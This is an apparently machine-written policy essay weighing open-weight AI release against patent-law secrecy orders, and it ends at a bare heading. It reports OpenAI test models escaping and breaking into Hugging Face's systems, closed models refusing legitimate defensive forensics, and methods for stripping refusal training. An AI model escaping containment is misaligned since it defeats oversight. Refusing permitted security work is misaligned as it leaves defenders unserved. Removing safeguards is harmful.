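# Reconciling open release of AI models with limits on hazardous capabilities

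## Open weights, the patent bargain and secrecy orders

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. Publishing them lets people run and adapt a system that few of them could afford to build. It also gives them any hazardous capabilities the model has, meaning abilities that could help someone cause grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about which models are safe to publish and who should decide.

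Patent law contains an older version of this conflict. Governments grant patents partly to get inventions published, but the United States can also order inventors to keep some inventions secret. It had this power briefly during the First World War and has had it again since 1940. How much of this history applies to AI depends on how closely model weights resemble patents.

### What holding the weights allows

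A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned, which is why the debate about openness centres on them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

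Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can study, change and share them, and can run the model on their own or rented machines. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of adapting a model to a minority language or to writing medical notes. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists some practical advantages: no data goes back to the developer, the user pays only for computing, and the provider cannot alter or discontinue a model the user depends on.

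Not everyone who has a model's weights can use them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights, and the safety organisation Concordia AI have written a joint guide to the risks, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the largest models take so much computing and expertise to serve and fine-tune that the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. That is somewhat reassuring, but probably less so each year if hardware gets cheaper and small models get better.

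When a developer sells access instead, the customer sends a request over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The weights never leave the developer's control, so the developer can log requests, block harmful ones, ban users and repair faults for everyone at once. When outside testers found serious faults in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, the company went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published.

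The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with all their data and code. One of the middle levels lets customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers. The AI company Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* claims that this captures most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor usage and revoke access. Such services are a form of gated access, in which a model is open only to vetted users or only through a service that the developer can monitor.

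### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often use that term for all of them. Developers usually publish the weights without the code and data that produced them. Some attach licences that restrict use, as Meta has done with its Llama models.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. The release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition* called for the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data. People disagreed about how much information to require. According to one account of the approved version, quoted by InfoQ (2024), it must be enough for "a skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release all the data itself. The explanatory notes to *The Open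 Source AI Definition 1.0* say the aim is to enable full reproduction without making it compulsory.

A company can therefore publish weights that let others run and modify a model while revealing very little about how the model was made. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that such a release can leave the model's data and development history opaque.

### Why publication is hard to reconcile with safety

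The conflict comes from two facts about published weights.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a takedown doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. As Tse and colleagues point out, keeping a model closed leaves a developer free to open it later, whereas an open release is permanent.

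People who hold a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it. Releasing the weights passes on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but not monitoring, account bans or most filters, which are part of the developer's service. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, resisted prompts designed to defeat its refusals. CAISI cautioned that, whatever the score on such a test, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Thinking Machines also does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard, although it publishes weights and would benefit if they were. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of modified models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and they expect even good defences only to make removal more laborious. Well-meaning users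 can also weaken the safeguards accidentally through ordinary fine-tuning.

Developers cannot recall released weights, and others can remove a model's safeguards. Either problem alone would be manageable, because developers could withdraw an abused model if weights were recallable, and an irrevocable release of a well-guarded model might be acceptable if its safeguards were permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement on safety research, gives this combination as the reason why managing misuse of open-weight models is a shared interest of all countries. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release a model based on what it could do without its safeguards.

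This problem affects a small number of models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the most advanced, so as not to burden everyone else. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its own leading models private, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The dispute is about what to do when a model is hazardous but also useful to publish, for reasons that range from research to privacy.

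### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right for a limited period, usually twenty years from filing, during which nobody else may make, use or sell the invention without permission. In return, the inventor publishes how the invention works. This exchange is called the patent bargain. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) sets out its purposes. The exclusive right lets firms earn back what they spent on research. The published description lets later inventors build on the work and allows anyone to produce the invention once the right expires.

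Scholars disagree about how well the disclosure half of the patent bargain works. Gross cites legal writers who think people learn little from patents, since attorneys have reason to reveal as little as they can and much of the information is available elsewhere. He also cites research that found inventors in some fields, such as nanotechnology, do read patents to learn from them.

Section 112(a) of the US patent statute requires an application to describe the invention in enough detail for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. Without this rule, called the enablement requirement, an applicant could get the exclusive right and keep the method secret.

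Patent law's disclosure requirement becomes dangerous when the invention is a weapon. An inventor seeking a patent on a new explosive must explain it well enough for another competent chemist to make it, and the patent office then publishes the explanation for anyone to read, including foreign armies. The applicant cannot leave out the crucial step, because an incomplete description does not qualify for a patent. The office also cannot simply treat weapons as a separate category, because some inventions have both military and civilian uses. Nestor's history of the subject, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, quotes a British brigadier general's remark from after the First World War that dynamite is "as useful to the sapper in war as to the quarrymen in peace".

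Nestor traces the first American secrecy orders, in the First World War, to the danger of this detailed disclosure. Congress revived the power in July 1940, before the country entered the Second World War, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended it into peacetime. Congress had reason to hurry because the coming peace treaty with Japan would otherwise have led automatically to the disclosure of inventions still under wartime orders.

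A secrecy order forbids disclosure of an invention in a patent application and suspends the grant of the patent. It binds the applicant and anyone else who knows of the invention until the government formally rescinds it, after which the patent can be granted and published. The order thus suspends both halves of the patent bargain, the public's access to the description and the inventor's exclusive right. Nestor calculates from official figures that an average of 6,115 orders a year have been in effect recently, the great majority of them on inventions by government employees or contractors.

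### How the two systems correspond

| Patents | AI models |
|---|---|
| Applicant who seeks a patent | Developer who wants to publish a model |
| Published patent | Published weights |
| Skilled reader who makes the invention | User who downloads and runs the model |
| Secrecy order | Withheld weights |
| Rescission, followed by publication | Later release of the weights |

The patent system and model release are most alike in timing. A government cannot make a published patent secret again, and a developer cannot recall every copy of a released model, so in both systems the restriction has to come before publication. Secrecy can always be lifted later. The row on secrecy orders is a weaker comparison, because a government imposes a secrecy order, whereas a developer who withholds weights usually does so by choice, often because selling access pays better.

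There are two larger differences, and both affect almost every question about how to design a rule for weights.

**A patent only describes an invention, whereas a model's weights are the working invention itself.** A patent's reader still has to find the materials, build the device and get it to work, and the law presumes that the reader already has ordinary skill in the field. A model's user needs a suitable computer but much less skill, because the skill is in the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and written working attacks without human guidance. Someone with the weights of such a model could use it to find flaws without first having to build it from a patent's description.

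Publishing a model's weights is generally more dangerous than publishing a description of the same ability, but how much more depends on the hazard. A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, but it can mostly only give advice on a biological weapon, and somebody must still do the laboratory work. For biology, publishing weights is therefore closer to publishing a description, though a model can also answer questions.

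A release of weights alone would also fail patent law's enablement requirement, because weights do not tell a skilled person how to make the model. The OSI's definition comes much nearer to meeting it, since it requires enough information for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. A patent contains both the disclosure and the hazard, so a government cannot suppress one without suppressing the other. An AI developer, however, could publish a great deal about how it built and tested a model and still withhold the weights. The difference may also matter in court, because a secrecy order restrains an inventor's words, while Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all.

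**A developer who posts weights, unlike a patent applicant, doesn't ask the state for a right.** Secrecy review begins when an inventor files a patent application, which the patent office has to examine anyway, so the office sees the invention before it publishes the patent. A developer can upload weights to a public site before any official has looked at them. The state also has less leverage over the developer. An inventor who breaks a secrecy order risks losing the patent, as well as a fine or prison, but a developer who publishes weights has no patent at stake and may not want one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access to a model after releasing it. The company can therefore make money from open weights without an exclusive right.

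The patent office's advantage here is limited. Gross notes that firms might avoid the risk of a secrecy order by never applying for a patent, and in 1945 the officials who ran the wartime programme worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. Still, an inventor who doesn't apply gives up the chance of a valuable patent, while a developer who skips a voluntary review of its weights gives up little or nothing.

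A government can of course create a duty where no application exists, and China may be about to. In July 2026 Reuters revealed that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Beijing has since announced draft export controls, the subject of CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

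## What each demand for openness requires

China's draft controls worry people abroad because so many of them use Chinese models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke warned that losing these models could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry. Those users want open weights for different reasons, such as low prices, privacy or independence from American companies. Some could manage with much less than the newest model's weights, and anyone designing a limit on releases needs to know which users those are.

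### The case for a commons

Supporters of open release often treat weights as a commons, a resource that anyone may use without asking permission. Hrant Kostanyan, who leads AI governance at the open-model developer Reflection, compares them to roads and power grids in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). In one way, weights are better suited to sharing than roads, because copying them doesn't leave less for anyone else.

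The best-known statement of this case is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Its 25 original signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations, but not Anthropic or Thinking Machines.

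The signers argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect open weights to create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model makers. Customers could keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, while outside researchers could look for faults and develop safeguards. Many signers would profit from this, including Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs a model. Their commercial interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, and people with quite different interests make them too.

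On competition, Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of requests to hosted language models from American businesses' working products. A price rise, fault or change of policy at one of them would affect every business that relies on it. Thinking Machines is more concerned about expertise. It believes that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and so should be able to shape their own models. It fears that without strong open models, only a few laboratories will understand how to train and run them.

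Others care most about user control. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, applies the point to political dissidents in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model sends the plan to a company, and a government can demand it from the company.

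Governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. The department later reversed the decision, but competitors had responded within days. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the block and promoted it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

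Beijing's draft controls followed four months later. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS treats them as a potential shift in China's long support for open models and considers the consequences for AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to make its own choices about AI. Countries that adopted Chinese weights to avoid depending on Washington may depend on Beijing for the next version.

### Amodei's case for limits

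Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter three days after it appeared. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

He also argued that a ban would address neither of his main concerns. He is most worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so it hardly matters whether the weights of other models are public. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights carry more of this risk than closed models. But a ban would stop only legitimate American businesses from using them, and those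 businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He would rather restrict China's access to chips, deter large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei doesn't specify what should happen to an open model that fails such a test, which is why Alexander finds the post ambiguous. Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a failed test stops a release, mandatory testing would limit open weights even without a ban. That may well be the right policy, but supporters of open weights can reasonably ask how many models it would stop.

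### Whether broad access helps defenders

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but he disagrees about security. The signers write that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, and that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders and make safeguards harder to develop.

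An incident in July 2026 supports the signers. Experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kostanyan reports that when Hugging Face's security staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the evidence because it looked like hacking. The staff needed a capable model that would do the work immediately, so they used GLM-5.2, an open model.

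Kostanyan concludes that restrictions mostly handicap defenders, because sophisticated attackers already have capable AI. That argument leaves out unsophisticated attackers. Security experts told CyberScoop that low-level criminals, who until now lacked the skill or money for serious attacks, are among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools. Thinking Machines considers the overall effect uncertain. Defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use the same model against the many systems that nobody has repaired yet.

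The answer probably differs between hazards. The letter's argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks and doesn't discuss biology. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it with an update. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't remove that difference in speed.

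Alexander is less worried about acting too late. He points out that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and that AI will double the effectiveness of their attacks before it multiplies it a thousandfold. He expects governments to react strongly to the first small disaster. He admits that there might be no small disaster to serve as a warning, because attacks are so rare and AI progress is so fast. He doesn't address the problem that a ban passed after the first attack wouldn't remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

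### The least that would satisfy each demand

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the main benefits of open models come from anyone being able to access, inspect and alter their weights. But few users need to do all three, and even fewer need to do so with the newest model. The letter's signers nearly concede this when they recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller models for other work.

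The table shows the minimum needed to satisfy each demand and how much that minimum conflicts with withholding the weights of a new, hazardous model.

| Demand | Least that would satisfy it | Conflict with withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | A cheap service, or weights of an older or smaller model | Little |
| Knowing how a model was made | Documentation | Little |
| Competition | Weights of a fairly recent model | Some, growing with the delay |
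| Defence against attacks | A service for vetted defenders, without the usual refusals | Some, for defenders whom nobody has vetted |
| Outside safety research | Research access to the newest model, and weights of older ones | Some, especially if the developer picks the researchers |
| National independence | Weights of a capable model held at home, and several sources of later ones | Some, though the copy need not be public |
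| Privacy | Weights of a model that users can run themselves | Real where weaker models can't do the work |
| Permanent availability | Weights of the particular model a user relies on | Real while that model remains hazardous |
| Freedom from the developer's control | Weights of a model as capable as the user wants | Direct |

**Low cost.** Someone who only wants cheap answers has no reason to care where the weights are. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Open weights help keep prices low because rival companies can host the same model, but this works with older models too. Even a cheap service doesn't help people who have no way to pay for it. Gladstein notes that closed services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which he says excludes billions of people. They would need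 either a free service or a model they can download.

Weights alone would not satisfy the demand to know how a model was made. Thinking Machines is right that people can examine weights for the assumptions and biases of those who trained the model, but they need a description of the training data to find out where a bias came from. A developer can publish that description separately from the weights, leaving out any details that would help others reproduce a hazardous capability.

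**Competition.** A supplier can't raise prices much if its customers can switch to something nearly as good. A model several months old is probably nearly as good for most work, but it isn't for the hardest tasks, so a long delay before open release would leave the most expensive part of the market to closed models. Government money could offset some of this. Hedlin proposes that Washington promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

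**Defence against attacks.** Defenders can benefit from a hazardous model without having its weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences. A similar arrangement might have helped Hugging Face if somebody had approved the company before the attack and the model hadn't refused. A small hospital is much less likely to get such approval. The Hugging Face case isn't evidence that an old model would be good enough, because GLM-5.2 was only about a month old.

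### Who chooses the researchers

Research access raises a harder problem, because the developer may still decide who can study its model. Kostanyan calls safety that outsiders can't verify "a bet". He objects that closed laboratories design their own safety tests, grade the results and publish them, while most independent researchers can't inspect the weights or repeat the work.

Thinking Machines proposes to give vetted safety researchers access to a model's internal workings before releasing it. Being able to revoke access is useful against criminals, but a researcher with an embarrassing finding might worry about losing it. Like closed developers, the company chose who tested its Inkling models before release, in this case four organisations. But it then published the weights, so anyone could check the conclusions.

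Kostanyan's objection is a good one against programmes in which the developer selects the researchers. It is weaker where an independent body selects them and the developer can neither end their access nor block publication. Such a body could verify a developer's safety claims without any public release. It would still miss people who never apply or whose ideas look unpromising, such as students with no publications, whereas people can read a patent without having to justify their interest.

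Older open models would meet part of this need. Thinking Machines credits open weights with several discoveries about how poorly refusal training works. Researchers found that specially optimised text can defeat it, that they could remove it by altering a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Since open models have generally trailed closed ones, researchers evidently didn't need the most advanced model for this work. These discoveries support the letter's view that outsiders improve safety, although they also taught people how to disable safeguards. Older weights are less helpful for studying behaviour that appears only in the newest models. Giving independently chosen researchers access to those models is a reasonable substitute for publishing the weights, though not as good.

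### Demands that need the weights

A foreign service can't provide national independence, as the American controls of June 2026 showed. Downloaded weights are more secure, because a model already on a country's own computers keeps working whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But the country has no claim on the next model. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia, and argues that weights are useless without the systems around them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that most smaller companies selling "sovereign" AI build on foreign foundations.

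Even the newest weights would therefore give most countries only partial independence. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out what it depends on and diversifies its suppliers and partners. A government that needs a hazardous model could perhaps obtain a private copy under an agreement with the developer. Somebody might steal the copy, so this would be riskier than a hosted service, but it would be much less risky than publishing the weights.

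Privacy depends on where the model runs. A company might accept a provider's promise to protect its data, but Gladstein's dissident can't rely on one, because providers comply with some government requests and spies or rogue employees may steal what users type. She needs weights that she can run on her own computer. She doesn't need the strongest model, and Kimi K3 would be far too large for a laptop. But Gladstein says models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. A limit on the most capable models would leave her plenty of smaller ones for now. The conflict between her privacy and such limits will grow if models that fit on a laptop become hazardous too.

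Those who demand permanent availability need continued access to one particular model. A scientist repeating an experiment or a hospital that has approved a specific version may be unable to substitute a newer one, and only having the weights guarantees that the developer won't change or withdraw it. This guarantee matters most when the developer is about to retire the model, so the developer could publish the weights then. Alexander estimates that the best open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones for several years. At that rate, other open models will often have matched a model's hazardous capabilities by the time its developer retires it, so publishing it would add little danger.

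The demand for freedom from the developer's control conflicts most directly with limits on hazardous capabilities. Alexander complains about how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable refused biology questions. A biologist with legitimate work may well want a model without that restriction, but a bioterrorist would want one too. An older open model would give the biologist freedom but not the ability that made the newer model worth having. A vetted service could provide that ability, but the biologist would have to ask for permission.

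## How a patent secrecy order works, from filing to release

An inventor under a secrecy order must ask permission to share the invention with foreigners, or sometimes with anyone. The patent office screens every application and sends the sensitive ones to defence agencies, any of which can require the office to impose an order. The rules are in sections 181 to 188 of the US patent statute, and most of the practical detail is in the office's manual for examiners.

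### From wartime power to permanent law

The encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* says that a 1917 law let the Commissioner of Patents keep an invention secret "until the end of the war". A 1940 law revived this power, but Gross explains that an inventor who broke an order lost only the patent rights, and that the law didn't cover inventors who had applied for a patent abroad before applying at home. Congress closed that gap in 1941 by requiring official consent for foreign applications. It also added a fine of up to $10,000 and a prison term of up to two years.

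During the war, technical staff from four agencies read the applications that examiners thought relevant to national defence. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, and inventors had no right of appeal. The government lifted most of the orders together in November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

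The power to issue new orders continued until Congress replaced it with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which despite its name became law in February 1952. The Act kept the wartime penalties but limited each order to one year unless an agency renewed it, and it let inventors appeal. The 1940 law covered disclosures that might harm "the public safety or defense", whereas today's statute refers only to national security.

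### Screening and referral

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens applications as they arrive, according to its manual chapter *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2022). Screeners look for anything that might affect national security if made public, using a list of sensitive subjects whose current version is classified. Other examiners must report sensitive material they notice later, for instance in an amendment.

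This first check is quick. According to a court filing by the patent examiners' union, about 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners screen some 600,000 applications a year alongside their other duties, and they spend little more than two minutes on each. The trade publication IPWatchdog covers the filing in *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*. The union had a reason to understate the screening, because it wanted to show that security is a minor part of the office's work. But two minutes may well be enough to decide whether a specialist should look at an application.

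Under the Act (U.S. Code, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*), the next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, the Commissioner must impose an order when the interested agency says that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner refers the application if disclosure might be detrimental, but an order requires a defence agency to conclude that it "would" be.

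The Act's wording therefore gives private inventors slightly more protection. The difference may be small in practice, because both tests depend on an official's opinion and the Act doesn't define detriment.

The agencies that review private applications include the Defense Department and the Department of Energy, which took over this role from the Atomic Energy Commission. The President can designate others, and past presidents have added the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Within the Pentagon, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) circulates each application electronically to the armed services and defence agencies, then returns a collective recommendation, according to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*. Everyone who reads a private application must sign a dated acknowledgement that goes into the application's file, so an inventor whose unpublished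 idea leaks can find out which officials saw it.

If any one agency finds that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The patent office finds the sensitive applications and administers the orders, but the agencies make the security judgement. That seems sensible, since patent examiners aren't experts on foreign militaries. The drawback is that the agencies aren't responsible for the benefits of publication.

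The patent office normally publishes an application eighteen months after filing, which leaves plenty of time for a security review. It won't publish an application under review until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later. Most reviews can therefore finish without delaying publication. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights next week leaves no such interval, so an equivalent review would have to start much earlier or delay the release.

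### What an order forbids

An order covers the invention, not just the application. According to USPTO's manual section *Secrecy Orders* (2022), applicants may not publish the invention in any form. They also may not describe it to anyone who didn't already know of it, including their own employees, except as the order permits. The order extends to any other application that contains a significant part of the same material.

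If an applicant has already told an American in the United States about the invention, the applicant must promptly warn that person about the order and the penalties. If the applicant has told a foreigner, the applicant must report the conversation to the patent office and must not mention the order to the foreigner, presumably because news of it would reveal which ideas the US military takes seriously.

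Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, under section 186 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. The Commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned, and the applicant then loses the patent and any claim to compensation. Congress has not raised the fine since 1941. Because $10,000 is trivial for a large company today, the real deterrents must be prison and the loss of the patent. A rule for model weights that copied only the fine would do very little to deter disclosure.

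The office continues to examine an application under a secrecy order, although it suspended examination during the Second World War. Staff delete the file from the office's image system, convert it to paper and give it to an examiner with a security clearance. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) adds that the office keeps these records in a locked vault. If the invention qualifies for a patent, the office tells the applicant and suspends the case. If the examiner rejects the application, the applicant must still appeal to keep it pending, but the appeal board normally won't hear the case until the order ends.

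This arrangement helps inventors because most of the work of getting a patent may already be done when the government lifts an order. A reviewer of AI models could likewise finish its other checks while a restriction lasts, so that the developer could publish as soon as the restriction ended.

### The three types of order

The manual divides orders into three types, which restrict the applicant in quite different ways.

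| Type | What it covers | What the applicant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | Important technology with military or space uses that is subject to export limits | Use and share the information where this wouldn't lead to an illegal export, and apply for patents in listed allied countries |
| Type II | Classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Share it under the ordinary rules for classified material |
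| Type III | Other harmful information, including classifiable information whose owner has no such agreement | Share it with nobody unless the Commissioner consents in writing or the order includes a permit |

The types aren't numbered in order of strictness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* describes a range from simple export prohibitions up to classification, which is a fair description of Types I and II. But a private inventor might well find Type III the most restrictive. A defence contractor with a Type II order can discuss the invention with colleagues who have the right clearance, whereas an inventor with an unmodified Type III order can't even tell a new employee. According to the manual, Type III orders quite often include a permit that relaxes these limits.

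Just over half of recent secrecy orders are Type I, the mildest type. Patent office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* list 674 new orders in the five fiscal years to 2024, of which 355 were Type I. These orders are closer to export controls, because they let the inventor use the technology domestically and share it with some people.

This middle option isn't available for open weights, because a developer can't publish a file on the internet for Americans only. The nearest equivalent for a model is gated access.

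### Permits, petitions and renewal

An applicant who wants to show a restricted invention to someone can petition for a permit. In the petition, the applicant must explain the purpose of the disclosure and give details of any security clearance the recipient is known to have. An applicant who wants to file abroad must also name everyone who will handle the papers and vouch for their "loyalty and integrity". Organisations that routinely need to share restricted applications can ask for a general permit.

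An applicant can also petition to have the whole order lifted, for example by showing that somebody has already published the same idea. The applicant can also delete the sensitive passages. The sponsoring agency may then agree to lift the order, but only if the remaining description still meets the enablement requirement.

The patent office forwards these petitions to the defence agency that asked for the order, and that agency decides them. An applicant whose petition fails has sixty days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely, since applicants may not know why an agency objected to their invention.

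Few owners petition for relief from a secrecy order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the USPTO estimates that it will receive about five petitions a year to lift an order and about twenty to modify one or permit a disclosure. More than 6,000 orders are in force. Petitions may be rare partly because they are hard to win, but most orders also cover government-funded inventions, whose owners often have little reason to object.

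An order lasts one year. The sponsoring agency can renew it any number of times by notifying the Commissioner that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the applicant receives notice of each renewal. An order in effect during a war instead continues until a year after hostilities end, and one in effect during a national emergency declared by the President continues until six months after the emergency ends.

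In principle, yearly expiry favours the inventor, because the order lapses unless the agency renews it. But the agency doesn't have to convince anyone outside the government, and the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that most orders are renewed year after year. An official has to sign each renewal, but could do so without thinking hard about whether the danger has passed.

When the agency decides that disclosure would no longer be harmful, it notifies the Commissioner, who may then rescind the order. Once the order is rescinded, the office can issue the formal notice of allowance it has withheld, and the application proceeds to grant and publication. If the application contains information that is also classified under other rules, the applicant must still protect that information until the responsible authority declassifies it.

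### Stopping inventors from filing abroad first

A secrecy order might come too late if the inventor had already applied for a patent abroad, so Section 184, as printed in the U.S. Code (2017), requires a foreign filing licence. Without one, nobody may apply abroad for a patent on an invention made in the United States until six months after filing a U.S. application. The rule covers inventors of any nationality but only inventions made in the United States, so an American working in Paris doesn't need a licence.

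Most applicants get a licence with almost no effort, because filing a US application counts as a request for one. They learn from the filing receipt or another official notice whether the office has granted it. If six months pass without a secrecy order, the applicant can file abroad without a licence, although a later order can still prohibit this. Inventors who want to file abroad sooner can pay to petition for faster handling. The office expects about 7,100 such petitions a year, nearly all from people with no corresponding US application.

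Foreign filing licences are routine, but an inventor who files abroad without a required one can't receive a valid US patent on the invention. The law makes an exception for mistakes, provided the patent contains nothing that would justify a secrecy order. The patent office expects about 144 requests a year for this exception. A wilful violation carries the same fine and prison term as disclosing an invention that is under a secrecy order.

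The licence, like a secrecy order, doesn't apply to an inventor who never seeks a patent, although export regulations may still restrict what that inventor publishes. A rule requiring review of model weights would therefore need a trigger other than a patent application. It could still depend on where the model was trained, just as the licence requirement depends on where an invention was made. A company that trained a model in the United States then couldn't avoid review by publishing the weights through a foreign subsidiary.

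### How often the government uses the power

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect. The only total for fiscal 2025 is an unofficial one, 6,543, from the video *Your patent sucks*. It is consistent with the official figures, which have risen every year since 2020.

Orders on private inventors, called "John Doe" orders in the statistics, are a small part of the system, and their share of new orders varies widely from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) counted 49 among 121 new orders in fiscal 2016, or about 40%. Over the five years to fiscal 2024 there were 76 among 674, or about 11%, with none in 2024. The official statistics count these orders only in the year the government imposes them, so outsiders can't tell from the statistics what share of the 6,471 orders restricts private inventors.

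The overall share of applications placed under secrecy orders has varied widely. Gross reports 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. During the Second World War the office imposed an order on roughly one application in 25, about 200 times that rate. In fiscal 2024 it imposed 356 new orders, or about one per 1,700 applications if the union's figure of 600,000 applications a year holds for that year. The union said in its filing that there are usually only about 50 orders a year, which was accurate for 2020 but is now far too low.

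For a private inventor in peacetime the chance is smaller still, at about one in 40,000, based on 76 orders in five years and 600,000 applications a year. A government can therefore screen every application and restrict very few. But the wartime figures show how quickly this kind of power can expand when officials become frightened, and a comparable power over AI models would probably also be hardest to limit in a crisis.

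### Nuclear weapons, where patents are unavailable

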